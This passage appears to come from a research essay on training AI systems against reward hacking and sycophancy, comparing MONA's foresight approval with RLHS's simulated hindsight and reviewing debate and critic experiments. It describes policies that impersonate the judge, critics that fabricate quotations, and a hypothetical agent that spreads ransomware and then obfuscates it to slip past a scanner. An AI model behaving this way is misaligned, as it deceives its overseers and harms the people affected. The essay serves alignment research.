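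4. **Simulate the outcome with the overseer acting.** The overseer runs the rest of the sale in a realistic simulator and bases approval on the profit. This rules out hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but the agent can still nudge the overseer into completing one by accident.
5. **Simulate the outcome with the AI acting.** The agent runs the rest of the sale in the simulator. If the simulator were perfect, the agent would have much the same incentives as under ordinary RL. An imperfect simulator at least doesn't reward the agent for exploiting features of the real world that it leaves out.
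6. **Recreate ordinary RL.** The agent runs the whole sale in the real shop, and the overseer calculates approval from the final profit just as ordinary RL would. MONA then offers no benefit.

The ordering is based mostly on argument. The MONA team tested the second method and one version of simulated outcomes. That version, the loan experiment with a frozen copy, brought the bias back. Heath treats the ordering as a conjecture and has published software for testing parts of it.

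Neither paper places RLHS on this list. It seems closest to the fourth method because it bases the rating on a simulated outcome, but in RLHS the customer completes the task, not the overseer. This difference was small in the RLHS experiments because the same language model played both roles.

It could matter more with real people. A conscientious overseer won't knowingly complete a harmful plan, which partly protects the fourth method. A customer has no duty to notice that the assistant is misusing the simulation, and buys what looks best. But the customer in the store can only buy one of three products or leave, so the assistant has few hacks to steer towards. The simulation also ends before the assistant acts again. If it included a later conversation in which the assistant helped with a return, the policy's later behaviour would affect the rating of its first reply, and RLHS would move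 towards the fifth method.

Developers can also adjust how far ahead training looks. The MONA paper describes a version that counts the rewards of the next M steps and then adds approval for what comes after:

r_I(s₀, a₀) + γ r_I(s₁, a₁) + … + γᴹ r_I(s_M, a_M) + r_A(s_{M+1}, a_{M+1}).

Unlike a low discount factor, a cutoff at M steps gives nearby rewards nearly their full weight and later rewards none. The policy can learn from outcomes that arrive before the cutoff, and it relies on the overseer's judgement for later ones. This works best if harmful plans take longer than M steps, but a developer may not know in advance whether they do.

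Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, has also suggested a small exception for agents that use a computer. Before rating each action, the overseer could see its immediate result, such as the page that opens after a click. This one step of hindsight would prevent many simple mistakes. The risk seems low because a person can usually understand how a click led to a page. It grows when the overseer sees a month's profit without knowing how the agent produced it.

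### When outcomes are trustworthy

A simulated outcome is a good basis for a rating when someone can check it against a need the user stated beforehand, the policy can't alter it, and it shows everything that matters. The television example meets these conditions if the overseer also sees the other products and their prices. The customer asked for the cheapest set with 8K, and the assistant can't change the resolution of the one that arrives.

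Feedback fails for different reasons in other cases. The assistant that concealed the cheaper dishwasher did well under partial hindsight because the outcome did not show the alternatives. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the transplant patient who skipped a dose felt free the next day, and the conversation ended before any damage could appear. The loan decisions were easy to check, but the labels used to check them rewarded discrimination. In the invented shop, the overseer learned the outcome from a report that the agent controlled.

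The belief that you should wait 24 hours to report a missing person can be hard to correct with simulated hindsight, even though the stakes are high and the family's need is clear. The world model has to capture the harm that waiting can do. If it has learned the same misconception as the user, it may simulate a family that waits a day without harm, which would look like evidence for the false belief.

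Many cases of sycophancy have no suitable outcome to simulate. Someone who asks whether a poem is good, or whether they were right in an argument with a friend, may never learn anything that settles the matter. Judging a response by the user's stated need can even reward flattery. If a user asks for reassurance, a simulated user who feels reassured has received what the user requested, whether or not it was deserved.

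Hindsight feedback is therefore best suited to advice that can be checked against facts, such as whether a product fits, a program runs or a booking exists. The check should also come soon enough to include in the simulation. In other cases, someone still has to judge the reply itself, so overseers need to get better at recognising flattery.

### Helping overseers see through flattery

Farquhar and colleagues propose to do this through scalable oversight, a family of methods for helping a weaker overseer supervise a stronger AI system. The help usually comes from other AI. A critic model might point out errors in a reply, or two models might debate opposing answers in front of a judge. In the missing-person example, a critic could tell the overseer that police don't require a 24-hour wait, and the overseer could then look it up.

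Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge. The customer in the RLHS store is too. Judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate in experiments where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

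The best evidence that a critic can reduce reward hacking during training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a judge that had no answer key. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

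The baseline soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% nearly all did. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. The stability matters more than the two-point gain over the baseline, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

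The same study also asked the judge to choose between two solutions. This led to faster reward hacking than judging one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. RLHF usually collects such comparisons, and RLHS does too, so the result suggests that showing outcomes wouldn't be enough to fix the problem. However, the judge in that experiment saw no outcomes, and a clear one might have made it focus on correctness again.

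The critics also learned undesirable behaviors. Without a word limit, they wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. With a weaker judge, they fabricated quotations from the solution. Some were instructed to confirm correct solutions, but they learned to attack those too, because the training rewarded attacks. A critic trained this way on conversations would criticize a chatbot for agreeing with a user who was right. The penalty on agreement has a similar problem when the developer does not know whether the user's belief is false.

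Kenton and colleagues list sycophancy as a subject for future work. They warn that when a question has no objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sycophantic arguments from sound ones.

To be useful, a critic has to know something that the overseer doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems, without training any of them. Adding a critic raised a score for telling correct answers from incorrect ones by 7 to 16 percentage points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a general rule.

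Most of the improvement came from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, the rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. This is close to what a remedy for sycophancy needs to do, since endorsing a wrong answer rewards the policy for the error. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect. Developers could therefore add a critic to ordinary ratings with fairly little extra computation.

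#### Human overseers and their beliefs

People may benefit less than AI judges do. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people to answer hard questions with help from GPT-4, which got 75% of them right. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. Because GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong, a three-point loss in accuracy on its right answers would cancel a nine-point gain on its wrong ones.

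That tradeoff might still be worthwhile when training against sycophancy. A rating that penalises more false replies weakens the incentive to produce them, even if it also penalises some true ones. The result would depend on how many true replies it penalises and by how much.

In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's answers by searching online, and some also received research guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. This casts doubt on the idea that overseers can resist flattery by taking more time. An overseer who starts out believing a reply may use the extra research mainly to find reasons to keep believing it.

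An overseer's own opinions matter even more on questions of value. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) found that an AI judge's prior beliefs played a significant role in debates on subjective questions. Chatbot Arena users' preference for replies that endorsed invalid claims was also clearest in moral and personal disputes. Debate may therefore help least in some of the conversations where users most reward flattery.

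#### Sycophancy among the helpers

The models that assist an overseer can be sycophantic themselves. In some systems, several models discuss a question until they settle on an answer. Researchers also call this debate, although there may be no judge. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that models in such discussions abandoned correct answers after seeing what others had written. Telling them that correctness would be rewarded more than agreement didn't reduce these changes. According to *Jagged Judges* (2026), sycophancy between models has made group discussion produce worse results than a single model.

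A critic with an incentive to object should be less likely to concede. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. The judge's sycophancy may also matter less than the debaters' behaviour. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), instructing judges to be more or less sycophantic barely changed the accuracy of the final answers.

Human questioning can also trigger sycophancy. A model that changes its reply after an overseer challenges it may have recognised an error or simply given in, and *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these look the same from the outside. An overseer who rewards models for accepting criticism could train them to abandon correct answers, which is itself a form of sycophancy.

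*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) measured sycophancy directly and had much better results. It used an independent AI judge to check a model's reasoning before the model gave its final answer. Sycophancy fell to 0%, compared with 7–9% when models corrected themselves. The system accepted 88% of users' valid hints and wrongly rejected the rest, so it wasn't just rejecting everything they suggested.

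That system checks answers while the model is in use and doesn't change what training rewards. It shows that outside criticism can catch sycophancy, but a policy trained against the critic might still learn to flatter in ways the critic misses. No experiment seems to have trained a model through debate and then measured its sycophancy, so the proposal to keep foresight feedback and fix sycophancy by other means depends on results from related problems.

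A critic could also predict consequences, such as that a family who follows the advice will probably lose a day of searching. This would give the overseer some of the information that RLHS gets from simulation, but the overseer could examine the reasoning and reject it. In MONA's terms this is still foresight feedback, provided the overseer approves of the action because the explanation makes sense and not because they trust a forecast of a good result. Comparing this approach directly with RLHS, using the same store and overseers, would be worthwhile.

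### Earlier work on approval

Farquhar and colleagues trace the idea of training on approval instead of outcomes to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which had a similar aim to foresight approval. MONA turned that aim into a formal training method and tested it. Later research on human feedback found that people's ratings often already include a forecast of what an action will lead to. That finding fits both sides of the argument, since Farquhar and colleagues want to use those forecasts and Liang and colleagues worry about who influences them.

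A 2020 method called decoupled approval was also meant to guide an agent's effect on the future without rewarding the agent for its own later success. Farquhar and colleagues consider it similar to MONA but based on stronger assumptions. They also say decoupled approval is conceptually related to approval from a frozen copy, which failed in the loan experiment.

Process supervision rewards each step of a model's reasoning separately. Without MONA's restrictions, step-by-step rewards can still lead to multi-step hacks, as in the coding experiment.

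Richard Ngo questioned the value of short-sighted training in 2020, because a model may learn to plan towards a goal while it works on a task even if training never rewarded it for looking ahead. Farquhar and colleagues accept a version of this point. If developers give a model a lasting character, that character might lead it to pursue reward hacks that its training didn't directly encourage. Ngo's objection applies to hindsight feedback too, because a better rating doesn't guarantee that a model will adopt the goal behind the rating.

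### Whether current systems need MONA

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to rely on monitoring for now, except for safety properties so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate how monitoring could fail with an agent trained to make a profit using a computer. The agent learns to send emails that install ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A scanner that checks outgoing code detects the ransomware. If the developer then uses ordinary RL to penalise the agent for setting off the scanner, a capable agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognises it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra reward, because an overseer would see no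 reason to prefer it.

The advice to wait was for the systems of that time. Farquhar and colleagues expected monitoring to become insufficient as models grew more capable, so the advice may not hold for newer agents. Even where monitoring fails, MONA would help only with hacks encouraged by rewards for later steps.

A developer can use hindsight feedback for some of a system's actions and foresight feedback for others. A shopping assistant's answers to questions about televisions suit hindsight feedback, since the customer's need is clear and the assistant can't change the product. If the same assistant can also issue refunds and edit purchase records, the developer could rate those actions by foresight, before their effects reach the records that the overseer will later read. The developer would also have to keep the two sets of ratings separate, so that a good outcome after the sale earned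 no credit for the edits. Nobody has tested this combination, and the overseer would still have to judge edits that came with a persuasive explanation.
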